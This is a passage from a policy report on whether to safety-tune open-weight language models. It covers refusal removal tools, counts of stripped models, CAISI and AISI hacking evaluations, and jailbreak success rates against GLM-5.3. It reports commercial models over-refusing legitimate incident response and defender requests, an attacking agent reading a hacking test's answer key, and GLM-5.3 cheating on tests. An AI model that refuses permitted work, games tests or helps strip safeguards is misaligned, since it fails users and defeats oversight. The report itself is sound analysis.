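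Those who break a norm should also face some penalty. Mistral's was small in 2023: it received some bad press and added a notice, while supporters of faster AI development praised the release. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* reports that one of Silicon Valley's largest investment firms backed a developer of models without refusals. The uploader whose model Hugging Face removed in October 2026 lost one listing and kept the others. Companies that host or buy models could impose a larger penalty by refusing any that lack safety tuning, and their contracts and purchasing rules would show whether they do.

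## The view that safety tuning is pointless or harmful

Some safety researchers and officials worry that training an open-weight model to refuse requests makes a dangerous release look safe. Other critics, who make and use copies with the safeguards removed, object to a developer deciding what a program on someone else's computer will answer.

### Refusals as false assurance

Suppose a developer tests a new open-weight model on 100 tasks that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The safety-tuned model refuses nearly all of them and gives useful help with 2, while a copy with its safeguards removed would give useful help with 60. In this invented example, a developer who published only the first result would be describing the model that ordinary users meet, while a skilled attacker would have the copy without safeguards. The developer might not know about the 60 either, because a refusal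 doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

American officials have written this concern into guidance. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, covers large models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten public safety, even if their developers have added technical safeguards. It suggests testing a model with and without its safeguards, and fine-tuning it during the tests to find out the most it can do. It also advises developers to allow for attackers who could put in more effort than the testers did, and to consider leaving a margin of safety for methods discovered after release. That margin matters more for open weights, which cannot be recalled.

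Özcan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the decision to publish. They want developers to release the weights of advanced models only after showing that the risks are under control, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They write that one company can currently publish freely a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They also warn against taking comfort from the lack of a catastrophe so far, because models are advancing quickly and a developer could pass a dangerous threshold without noticing.

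Critics worry that policymakers will mistake a refusal rate for a measure of security. A refusal rate describes how a model responds when its safeguards are intact, and is very little evidence of how it will respond once someone has modified it. A policymaker who reads that a model refuses 98% of harmful requests could wrongly conclude that its safeguards would stop 98% of the people who try to misuse it.

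### Judging a release as if the refusals were gone

These critics therefore want developers and regulators to judge a release as if the model's refusals had already been removed. That is compatible with safety tuning, because whether to publish a model and how to train it are separate decisions.

Let $B$ be the benefit of a release, $H_0$ the harm it would do without safety tuning, and $H_1$ the harm it would do with tuning, allowing for everyone who strips the model or downloads a stripped copy. The critics' rule is to publish only if

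$$B>H_0$$

A developer whose model passes still has to decide whether to tune it. If $C$ is again the cost of refusing legitimate requests, tuning is worthwhile when

$$H_0-H_1>C$$

NIST's draft recommends testing models without safeguards, but it also lists refusal training among the safeguards a developer can use. It describes existing safeguards as often brittle and recommends getting evidence that they work before relying on them. Narayanan and colleagues also valued alignment for everyday users, though they saw no use for it against skilled adversaries.

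The rule can block a release that would do more good than harm. Suppose an untuned model would provide 100 units of benefit and do 120 units of harm, and tuning would cut the harm to 60 but refusals would reduce the benefit by 10. The tuned release would have a net value of 30, but the rule would block it. If tuning cut the harm only to 118, the net value would be −28 and the rule would be right to block the release. The first case is more like harassment or bad advice. The second is more like the most serious risks, where most of the harm comes from skilled groups that will remove the refusals anyway. It therefore makes sense to ignore refusals when assessing whether a model could help with a biological weapon, and to give them some credit when assessing everyday harms.

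If a regulator gave refusals no credit, it would also give developers one less reason to train models to refuse. Developers that sell products would still have their customers to consider, but a company that publishes weights and sells nothing might not bother.

### Decisions that rested on refusals

If refusals give false assurance in practice, someone should have made a decision that they would not have made without them. Meta's release of Llama 2 is a partial example, because Meta held back one size for lack of red teaming. But it published base models in the other sizes, and it can hardly have thought that refusals made those safe. Its later practice is harder to judge. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released a newer series of open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, so outsiders could not tell whether it had considered what the models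 would do without their refusals.

OpenAI is a counterexample. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs* says that tests of gpt-oss after it was deliberately trained to be harmful contributed to the decision to release the model.

An official who applied the EU's Code of Practice carefully would give little credit to refusals alone, because the Code calls for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code also encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, since monitoring misuse afterwards is difficult.

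A few cases like these cannot show how common the mistake is. Researchers could learn more from an experiment with the people who choose models for companies. Half would read a description of an open-weight model that included a high refusal rate, and half would read the same description without it. If the first half planned fewer tests of their own or more often left out a filter, they would be taking false assurance from the refusal rate. To see whether developers and regulators make the same mistake, a reader could check whether each conclusion in their published risk assessments would still hold if the refusal rate were zero.

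### The case for uncensored models

Eric Hartford, who makes models without refusals, published an early defense of them, *Uncensored Models*, in 2023. He explains that many open models of the time had learned to refuse by accident, because their developers had trained them on replies written by ChatGPT. In one case, ChatGPT had declined to help with "espionage" when given a harmless word puzzle about a spy who wants to hide the message "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success, and models trained on that reply were learning to do the same.

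Hartford's most basic argument is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." A toaster or a knife does what its owner wants, and he sees no reason why a model should be different. He also objects that the refusals reflected American popular culture and a liberal political slant, when other countries and groups might want something else. He says the refusals interfere with legitimate work, such as writing a novel with murderers in it, and with curiosity. He adds that people who want to build their own values into a model need to start from one that follows instructions but has no built-in values.

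Ownership is a good reason to let people change a model, but a weaker reason for developers not to safety-tune it, because open weights already give the owner the control that Hartford wants. The owner only has to remove the refusals or find a copy without them. If that takes ten minutes, the training is a minor obstacle to novelists and fraudsters alike, and tougher safeguards would hinder both more. Critics who call the refusals trivial to remove therefore can't also call them a serious loss of freedom for people who know how to remove them.

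Hartford's point about building one's own values into a model is harder to answer. A base model would not meet this need because it lacks instruction training, and a copy with its safeguards removed may retain traces of the original training. A developer could meet the need by publishing a second version that is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. However, that would also save people who want to misuse the model the trouble of finding a copy without safeguards.

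Hartford's argument about curiosity is his weakest. He is right that wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one, but a model that answers everyone who is curious also answers the few who intend to build one. He holds users responsible for what they do with the output, as they would be for what they do with a knife. That establishes who is to blame after an attack but does little to help the victims.

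Hartford sees some value in safety tuning. He calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and says that alignment gives the company behind such a service political, legal and public-relations protection. Lambert took a similar view of the legal benefit that year. Hartford's complaint is about models that people run themselves, and he wants uncensored versions to exist alongside the tuned ones.

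Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the tool developer who calls refusals "censorship", made a narrower argument in 2026. He told Stokel-Walker that removing them only "turns a model into an answering machine". Having a model without refusals doesn't prove bad intentions, but the problem is that such a model also answers harmful requests.

In 2024 Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal workings could determine whether it refused a request. The discovery helped explain how refusals work and provided the scientific basis for removing them. When Stokel-Walker asked him whether platforms should allow models with their refusals removed, Arditi said, "I honestly feel a bit torn".

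### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known case of refusals doing harm came after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when commercial models refused to help the company investigate. The attacking agent had taken tens of thousands of actions, too many for people to read through quickly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company wanted AI models to reconstruct the attack, identify which passwords and keys the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

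Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to a later report by Hugging Face, they "refused a large part of that work". With GLM-5.2, the company finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng concludes from the episode that open weights make cyber defense easier. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), he points out that a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models failed to help with the defense, and an open one did help. The attacking agent ran on models that OpenAI was testing, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they read the answer key to a hacking test. Ng compares a model to a hammer, whose safety depends more on how people use it than on how someone made it,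 and he would put more effort into responsible use than into making models "safe".

Ng was arguing against restrictions on open models, and the case supports that argument. It is much weaker evidence against safety-tuning them. The models that refused were hosted, and some of the blocking may have come from external filters instead of training. The model that helped, GLM-5.2, was itself safety-tuned. Hugging Face names Z.ai's own release and mentions no changes to its refusals, so the investigation apparently succeeded with them in place. GLM-5.2 may have been better trained to recognize legitimate work, or it may just have been less strict.

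Neither Hugging Face nor Ng rejects safeguards altogether. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and Ng thinks models should refuse clearly criminal requests and requests for detailed instructions on harming people. Hugging Face advises that, before an attack, teams choose and check a capable model they can run in-house. That would also be the time to find out what the model refuses, so that nobody has to alter it during an attack. A team with the weights can try to fix a bad refusal, whereas Hugging Face could only complain to the providers of the hosted models.

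### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to language models during an American competition in which they defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals.

| Model | Kind | Legitimate requests refused |
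|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 6.6% |

The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malicious software, but none about analyzing logs. Hugging Face was also analyzing logs, so the attack commands in its logs probably mattered more than the type of task.

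The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Such words only partly explain the refusals, however. Campbell and colleagues trained a program to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each request's meaning. Given one refused request and one answered request, it would pick out the refused one about 83% of the time. A program using only the presence of suspicious words or a claim of permission would do so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

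The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they had permission, for example by explaining that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed the explanations from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The explanations themselves therefore seem to have caused some of the refusals, even if students gave them mainly when a request looked suspicious. Attackers often pretend to have permission, and the models may have learned to refuse requests that mention it. The models refused half of the requests that contained both a suspicious word and a claim of permission, but that figure rests on few examples, since the averages imply that only about one request in twenty contained such a word.

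A person who gets a refusal can reword the request. Campbell and colleagues worry more about AI agents that defend a system without supervision, since an agent may give up on a step and still report the job as done. Even a low refusal rate could then matter. If an agent had to make 20 requests, each with Llama's 6.6% chance of refusal, and could not retry, it would get through all of them only about 26% of the time:

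$$(1-0.066)^{20}\approx 0.26$$

This assumes that refusals are independent. In the competition they clustered around similar requests, so an agent would more likely meet few or no refusals on some jobs and many on others.

Campbell and colleagues argue that over-refusal unfairly burdens defenders, because attackers can use models that don't refuse. With open weights, defenders can use such models too, but many work for organisations that would not allow an anonymous uploader's copy with the safeguards removed, so over-refusal still hinders them even when removal is easy. The three models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse less often, although Hugging Face's experience suggests that over-refusal was still a problem in July 2026.

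The low figure for Llama is encouraging for anyone who wants to safety-tune open weights, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning. Researchers could measure that effect by giving the same defensive tasks to an open-weight model and to a copy with its refusals removed, and comparing how many each completes. They should count finished tasks as well as refusals, because removing the refusals could also make the model less competent. The difference would give a first estimate of $C$ for one profession, and developers could use it to see which refusals they could drop without giving attackers much help.

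## Which version people actually use: tuned or stripped

The drawbacks of refusals affect only people who use a model that refuses, and so do most of the benefits. If nearly everyone runs the tuned version of an open-weight model, the training can protect most ordinary users and hinder most casual misusers. If stripped copies are easy to find and many people use them, tuning can still protect the customers of an ordinary companion app, but it does much less to slow misuse.

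Stripped models comply with far more unsafe requests than tuned ones. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 stripped models and five safety-tuned originals. On average, the stripped models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests and the originals with 19.2%. One poorly tuned DeepSeek model, which complied with 39%, raised the average for the originals. An AI model graded the replies, and on a sample of 300 it almost always agreed with Sokhansanj about whether a model had complied.

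### Counting stripped models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), the largest recent count, found 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies of such models, mostly compressed to run on home computers. 10a Labs searched the site for more than 50 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had posted. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, and GPT-5 classified about 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

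The people who publish originals tend not to be the ones who repackage them. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61% of them had published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. One of the three takes requests from users. Another has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models still circulate elsewhere.

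In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped how 17,104 models and their training data were related. They then trained a program to predict which ones lacked safeguards, based on those relationships and the models' descriptions. It identified 11,598. The researchers tested 84 of these and judged them all uncensored.

| Study | Data up to | Number found | What it counted | Total downloads |
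|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without proper safeguards, whether or not they ever had any | About 179 million |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Models labelled with words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 43 million |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | Models with safeguards removed on purpose | Not reported |

The difference in downloads comes mostly from how the models are defined. The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with about 20 million downloads, is the base version of Mistral 7B, which never had safeguards to remove. Most of the other models in their top ten are also standard releases, such as Mistral's chat models and the early GPT-Neo models. The ten account for 85 million downloads, nearly half of the total. The broad definition suits a study of cybercrime, since a criminal doesn't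 care why a model lacks safeguards, but it is unsuitable for measuring how many people choose a stripped copy over a tuned original.

Sokhansanj's list fits this question better, though it probably includes some role-play models that still refuse harmful requests. All the counts show growth. NPR, using a narrower definition, found that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 stripped models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

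### Before and after the removal tool

Much of the recent growth followed the release of Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's tool for removing safeguards in late 2025. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had published one rose from about 640 to more than 1,055.

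The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for about 54% of new originals in early 2026, or roughly 180 a month. About 155 a month were made in other ways, still well above the earlier average of 89. Production may already have been rising before the tool appeared. But many uploaders don't say how they removed the refusals, so the tool's true share could be higher.

In *Financial Times* tests in May 2026 involving the AI security company Alice, modified models answered questions about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the *Financial Times* report. Weidmann told the *Financial Times* that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's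 Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If that is typical, people who want a stripped copy of the latest model will seldom wait long.

Google called removal a known challenge and said that its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses its models' capabilities before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. Both responses concern the decision to release a model and give no indication of how many people use a stripped version.

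### Growth in applications

Applications are better evidence of use. 10a Labs also searched GitHub for software that uses, recommends or defaults to a stripped model, and found 1,643 projects. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before Weidmann's tool appeared, so the tool cannot have started the acceleration. The acceleration coincided with improvements in how models are distributed through Ollama, a free program that lets people download and run a model with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the projects mention Ollama, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the projects use a family of stripped models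 made by Eric Hartford, mainly because it is available in Ollama's library.

This is the study's most telling result because it supports the argument that the difficulty of removing refusals stops mattering once somebody shares a stripped copy. Application developers started building more software when they could get a stripped model that was easy to install. Apparently they needed that, not an easier way to strip a model themselves.

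However, this evidence rests only on timing. AI coding assistants were also improving in 2025, which made all kinds of software easier to write and publish. 10a Labs does not report whether applications built on tuned models grew just as fast. If they did, the growth would be weak evidence about stripped models in particular.

The company classed 411 of the projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which is a much looser test. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators. Most of the projects seem to have had small audiences. All of them together had received about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, or an average of about seven each.

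Some ready-made services reach more people. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored models, including one that reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, commissioned a stripped version of a Mistral model and offers it alongside mainstream ones. Customers of such services don't have to find a stripped model or run it themselves, which removes almost all the extra effort of using one.

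### From repositories to people

None of these counts measures how many people use stripped models. Each model or repackaged copy usually has its own page, or repository, on Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of the models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 account for 49.6% of all downloads. Ten thousand repositories of stripped models could therefore have fewer users than one popular tuned model.

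Downloads are a better measure, but many of them are automatic. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, describe a widely used program that downloads an old Meta model whenever its developers test their code, although hardly anyone uses the model for anything else. One person may also download the same model many times on different machines. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers.

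Automatic tests mostly use well-known standard releases, which inflates download counts for tuned models more than for stripped ones. Hosts also mostly run standard releases, so download counts miss many people who use tuned models through them. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either well enough to correct for it.

### An estimate of the stripped share

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) is the best source for total downloads. It tracks about 1,500 prominent open-weight language models, which by March 2026 had been downloaded 2.04 billion times from Hugging Face, six times the total a year earlier. Combining these figures with the studies of stripped models gives three rough estimates of the stripped share.

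| Basis | Stripped | Comparison | Stripped share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads up to September 2025 | 43 million | At least 649 million downloads of tracked originals | At most about 6% |
| Six months of downloads to May 2026, only for models made with Weidmann's tool | 13 million | About 0.9 to 1.35 billion downloads of tracked originals | About 1–1.5% |
| Repositories based on Qwen, March 2026 | About 3,800 | About 123,000 Qwen-based repositories in total | About 3% |

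The first estimate uses Sokhansanj's download total. Lambert and Brand put Qwen at 325.4 million downloads and Llama at 323.7 million in September 2025. If $S$ is the number of downloads of stripped models and $T$ the number for originals, the stripped share is

$$\frac{S}{S+T}\leq\frac{43.1}{43.1+649.1}\approx 6\%$$

The true share on this basis must be lower, because $T$ leaves out DeepSeek, Mistral, Google and every other developer.

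The second estimate relies on Weidmann's own figure. Qwen and eight other leading developers together had about 149 million downloads in December 2025 and 225 million in February 2026. The estimate assumes that the other months fell within that range, and it leaves out models stripped by other methods. If those were downloaded about as often, the share would be 2–3%.

The third estimate counts repositories, so it measures what people publish more than what they use. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 figure of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with about 180 to 210 added each day. Working back at that rate gives about 123,000 in March. The number of stripped models comes from the shares that 10a Labs reports for Chinese models and for Qwen.

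The first two estimates are also too high because the stripped totals include repackaged copies, while Lambert and Brand mostly count downloads from the original developers' pages. Repackaged tuned models are very popular too. Longpre and colleagues found that one community account, which converts other developers' models to run on home computers, received 16.4% of recent downloads of models less than a year old.

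The total number of downloads is also uncertain. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's claim that people downloaded its models more than three billion times in six months. theCUBE Research, using Hugging Face's figures, counts about two billion Qwen downloads. Either number would make stripped versions' share smaller than the estimates above.

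Stripped models therefore probably account for a few percent of downloads. Their share among people who run models at home could be well above that, because automatic downloads greatly inflate the totals for standard releases. But even if the share among these people were three times as high, a large majority would still be using a version that nobody had deliberately stripped.

### People who use a host

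The share is probably lower still among people who use open-weight models through a host. On 3 October 2025, Sokhansanj looked through the 529 models available on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, and found only one uncensored model.

The standard releases were clearly very popular, though a single model could have attracted a lot of traffic. Lambert and Brand report that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 accounted for up to 75.6% of the text processed by OpenRouter's ten most popular open models in June 2025.

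*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. According to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI, open models accounted for about 30% of the total, and role-play made up 52% of their use. Role-play is one of the main reasons people give for wanting models without refusals, yet many role-play users seem content with standard releases.

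Nobody has published the share of all open-weight use that goes through hosts. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter a poor guide to overall use because its range of models and users is limited and its figures favor models that are hard to get elsewhere. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, adds that the data exclude everyone who runs a model on their own machine. Small models are the most likely to be missing because they are easy to run at home, and they are also the ones people strip most often. 10a Labs found that 41% of its entries had between three and eight billion weights.

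### Servers left open to the internet

Researchers can rarely see what people run at home, but some owners accidentally leave their machines open to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a 2026 survey with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such machines running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order.

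At least 201 of the machines, about 0.1% of the total, ran models with a standard set of "uncensored" instructions to ignore their safeguards. But the researchers could read the instructions for only some models, roughly a quarter according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. If the other machines were similar, the share using these uncensored instructions would be about 0.5%. The researchers judged that 7.5% of the instructions they could read might enable harmful activity.

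These figures are weak evidence of how many people use stripped copies. Someone running a stripped copy has less need to tell it to ignore its safeguards, so a search for such instructions could easily miss that copy. A stripped Llama would also presumably count as part of the Llama family. The sample is also unrepresentative because careful owners don't leave their machines open. The survey does confirm that a great many people run open-weight models outside any host's control.

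### Few users, but which ones?

A stripped share of a few percent is good evidence that tuning protects ordinary users. Most of them use a version whose refusals nobody has deliberately removed, either because they use a host's standard models or because they download the original and don't modify it. Some will be using models that were never tuned, or whose safeguards an integrator accidentally damaged, but stripped copies are too rare to cancel out the benefit.

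The small share of people using stripped copies is weak evidence that tuning slows misuse, because misusers are probably a small minority too. Suppose a million people use a model, 10,000 of them want harmful help, and 30,000 people, or 3%, use a stripped copy. Those 30,000 could include all 10,000 misusers, along with 20,000 novelists, researchers and role-players, in which case tuning would have stopped none of the misusers. But the same 3% could include only 500 misusers, and tuning would then have kept the other 9,500 on a model that usually refuses.

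Hugging Face could improve the estimate using data it already has. It gave Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work there, download records that let them count each user only once a day in their study. Counting downloads of stripped models and their originals the same way would remove most of the repeated downloads. Hugging Face could also show how many accounts downloaded a tuned model first and a stripped copy soon afterwards, which would suggest that refusals led them to switch. Hosts could publish how much text each model processes, and a new scan of exposed machines could count the models whose names mark them as stripped.

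To learn who uses stripped copies, researchers would have to ask people who run models at home. An anonymous survey could cover which version they use, whether they tried the tuned one first, and which of their requests it refused. The results would probably give a fair picture of the novelists and role-players, but people who mean harm have the least reason to answer honestly.

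## Whether people who mean harm are stopped or slowed

For a refusal to put someone off, the model has to refuse what they ask for, they have to be using a version that still refuses, and they have to give up instead of trying again. Let $c$ be the share of harmful requests that a tuned model refuses, $m$ the share of misusers who use a tuned version, and $q$ the share who give up after a refusal. The share deterred, which the friction model called $g$, is then roughly

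$$g\approx c\times m\times q$$

Safeguards deter little opportunistic misuse if few misusers use a tuned version, if the model refuses few of their harmful requests, or if few of them give up after a refusal. Under Commey's illustrative values, safeguards are worth having if they deter about a third of opportunistic misuse. If 90% of opportunistic misusers used a tuned version and half of them gave up after a refusal, the model would have to refuse about 74% of their harmful requests to deter that much.

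The evidence on what models refuse is good, at least for hacking. The evidence on which models people choose for misuse is patchy, and there is almost none on whether those people give up.

### Hacking requests with and without a stated purpose

The most useful test of what an open-weight model refuses is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, completed in July 2026. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each openly stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. They covered planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage and evading defenses. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known ways of getting round refusals and used the one that worked best. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and its replies tended to contain less relevant detail than before.

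CAISI also gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The test uses real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful working attack it can. The tasks were not framed as openly malicious. GLM-5.2 could send up to 300 messages on each task, and it never refused.

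Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none out of ten about 6% of the time. But other tests of open-weight models had similar results. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated company network. AISI describes its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

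The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that after finding a flaw, an attacker can exploit it and a defender can repair it. Often only the stated purpose distinguishes their requests, so developers have a reason to make refusals depend on that purpose.

A refusal of this kind doesn't slow down someone who doesn't state a harmful purpose. It works like a shop assistant who refuses to sell a crowbar to anyone who mentions burglary. A burglar can get past the assistant by not mentioning it, which takes no skill, money or lying. Honest customers may have more trouble if the assistant also treats explanations as suspicious, as the models in Campbell and colleagues' study did when students said they had permission.

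The refusals may still stop people who reveal their purpose because they are angry, careless or very young. They can also work when something is hard to ask for without revealing the harm, such as a threatening message to a named classmate. Refusals could therefore work much better against harassment than against hacking, though CAISI did not test harassment.

Biology is different because a model can refuse a question for its subject, whatever the stated purpose. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of its sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but answered fewer than the other Chinese models. The American models had their developers' external filters switched on where these existed, while GLM-5.2 had only its training, so the gap between them may partly reflect those filters rather than training. CAISI also graded the answers for compliance and detail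 but not for correctness, so a confident but wrong answer would have counted against a model.

A 2023 experiment by Anjali Gopal and colleagues suggests how much a refusal can withhold when the user's purpose is plain. Volunteers used openly malicious prompts to seek help with obtaining and releasing a pandemic virus from two versions of Llama 2 side by side, one safety-tuned and one with the safeguards stripped out. The tuned version usually refused, while the stripped one gave some volunteers nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the virus. But $c$ was as high as it could be because the volunteers stated their intentions, and there was no comparison group using only a search engine. Everyone also had the stripped version, so the experiment shows that the two versions behaved differently but not how a real misuser would respond to a refusal.

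### Four to seven months behind

These gaps matter more as open-weight models become better at hacking. AISI compared them with closed models on 70 short tasks, from ones suited to a data analyst to ones requiring ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also lack active defenders. Still, both results put the gap near or below the low end of the six to ten months that AISI had measured through most of 2025.

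Open-weight models gain dangerous capabilities a few months after closed models do, which gives defenders time to prepare. During those months, anyone who wants to misuse such a capability has to get past the closed model's safety training and the company's filters and account checks. Once an open-weight model has the capability, its safety training can add to the delay only if it covers the dangerous task.

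Money isn't much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on the simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models.

In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the recent jump by two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released that month, did not match it. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, but UK AISI / CAISI found that it never achieved the most serious result on ExploitBench, the ability to run any program on the target. The leading closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

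### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced a much stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws, and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that the safeguards included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai said it had designed them to distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised testing.

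Safety training is the only safeguard that remains when someone downloads a model's weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights under the MIT license. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai delayed its release, but this only gave selected security partners a head start.

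CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), CAISI called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. That was close to the gap AISI had measured for GLM-5.2, even though the frontier had advanced a long way in the meantime.

Anthropic followed on September 29 with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers report that their attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. They conclude that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse".

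Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so a finding that an open rival is dangerous supports both its business and its earlier decision. The comparison with Claude also favors Anthropic because outsiders can't make a copy of Claude with its safeguards removed. Blanco gives success rates of 64%, 92% and 100% for three methods, and the 100% figure is for such a copy of the open model. Preventing this is a real advantage of a closed model, but the comparison is weak evidence of which company trained its model better. Blanco also cites a caution from The Decoder that the simulation ran no code, so the rates measure the model's willingness to help, not whether an attack would have worked.

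The 64% figure is still damaging because it was for unmodified weights. A test of the officially released GLM-5.3 by the AI security company Irregular supports the same conclusion. Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

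Anthropic's estimate of the model's ability also has some support. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded 12% of the time, close to Mythos Preview's 14%. In a harder test of attacks on other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 never did. Such scores may overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do on private software it has never seen. In a separate test on finding flaws planted in public code, Irregular found that the model drew on memorized code in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined.

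Anthropic used about $4,400 worth of computing to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards on its first attempt. The model's refusal rate on standard tests fell from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, with almost no loss of ability. People who want to misuse the model don't have to pay that, because several developers published versions with the safeguards removed within days of its release.

### The attacks that did not come

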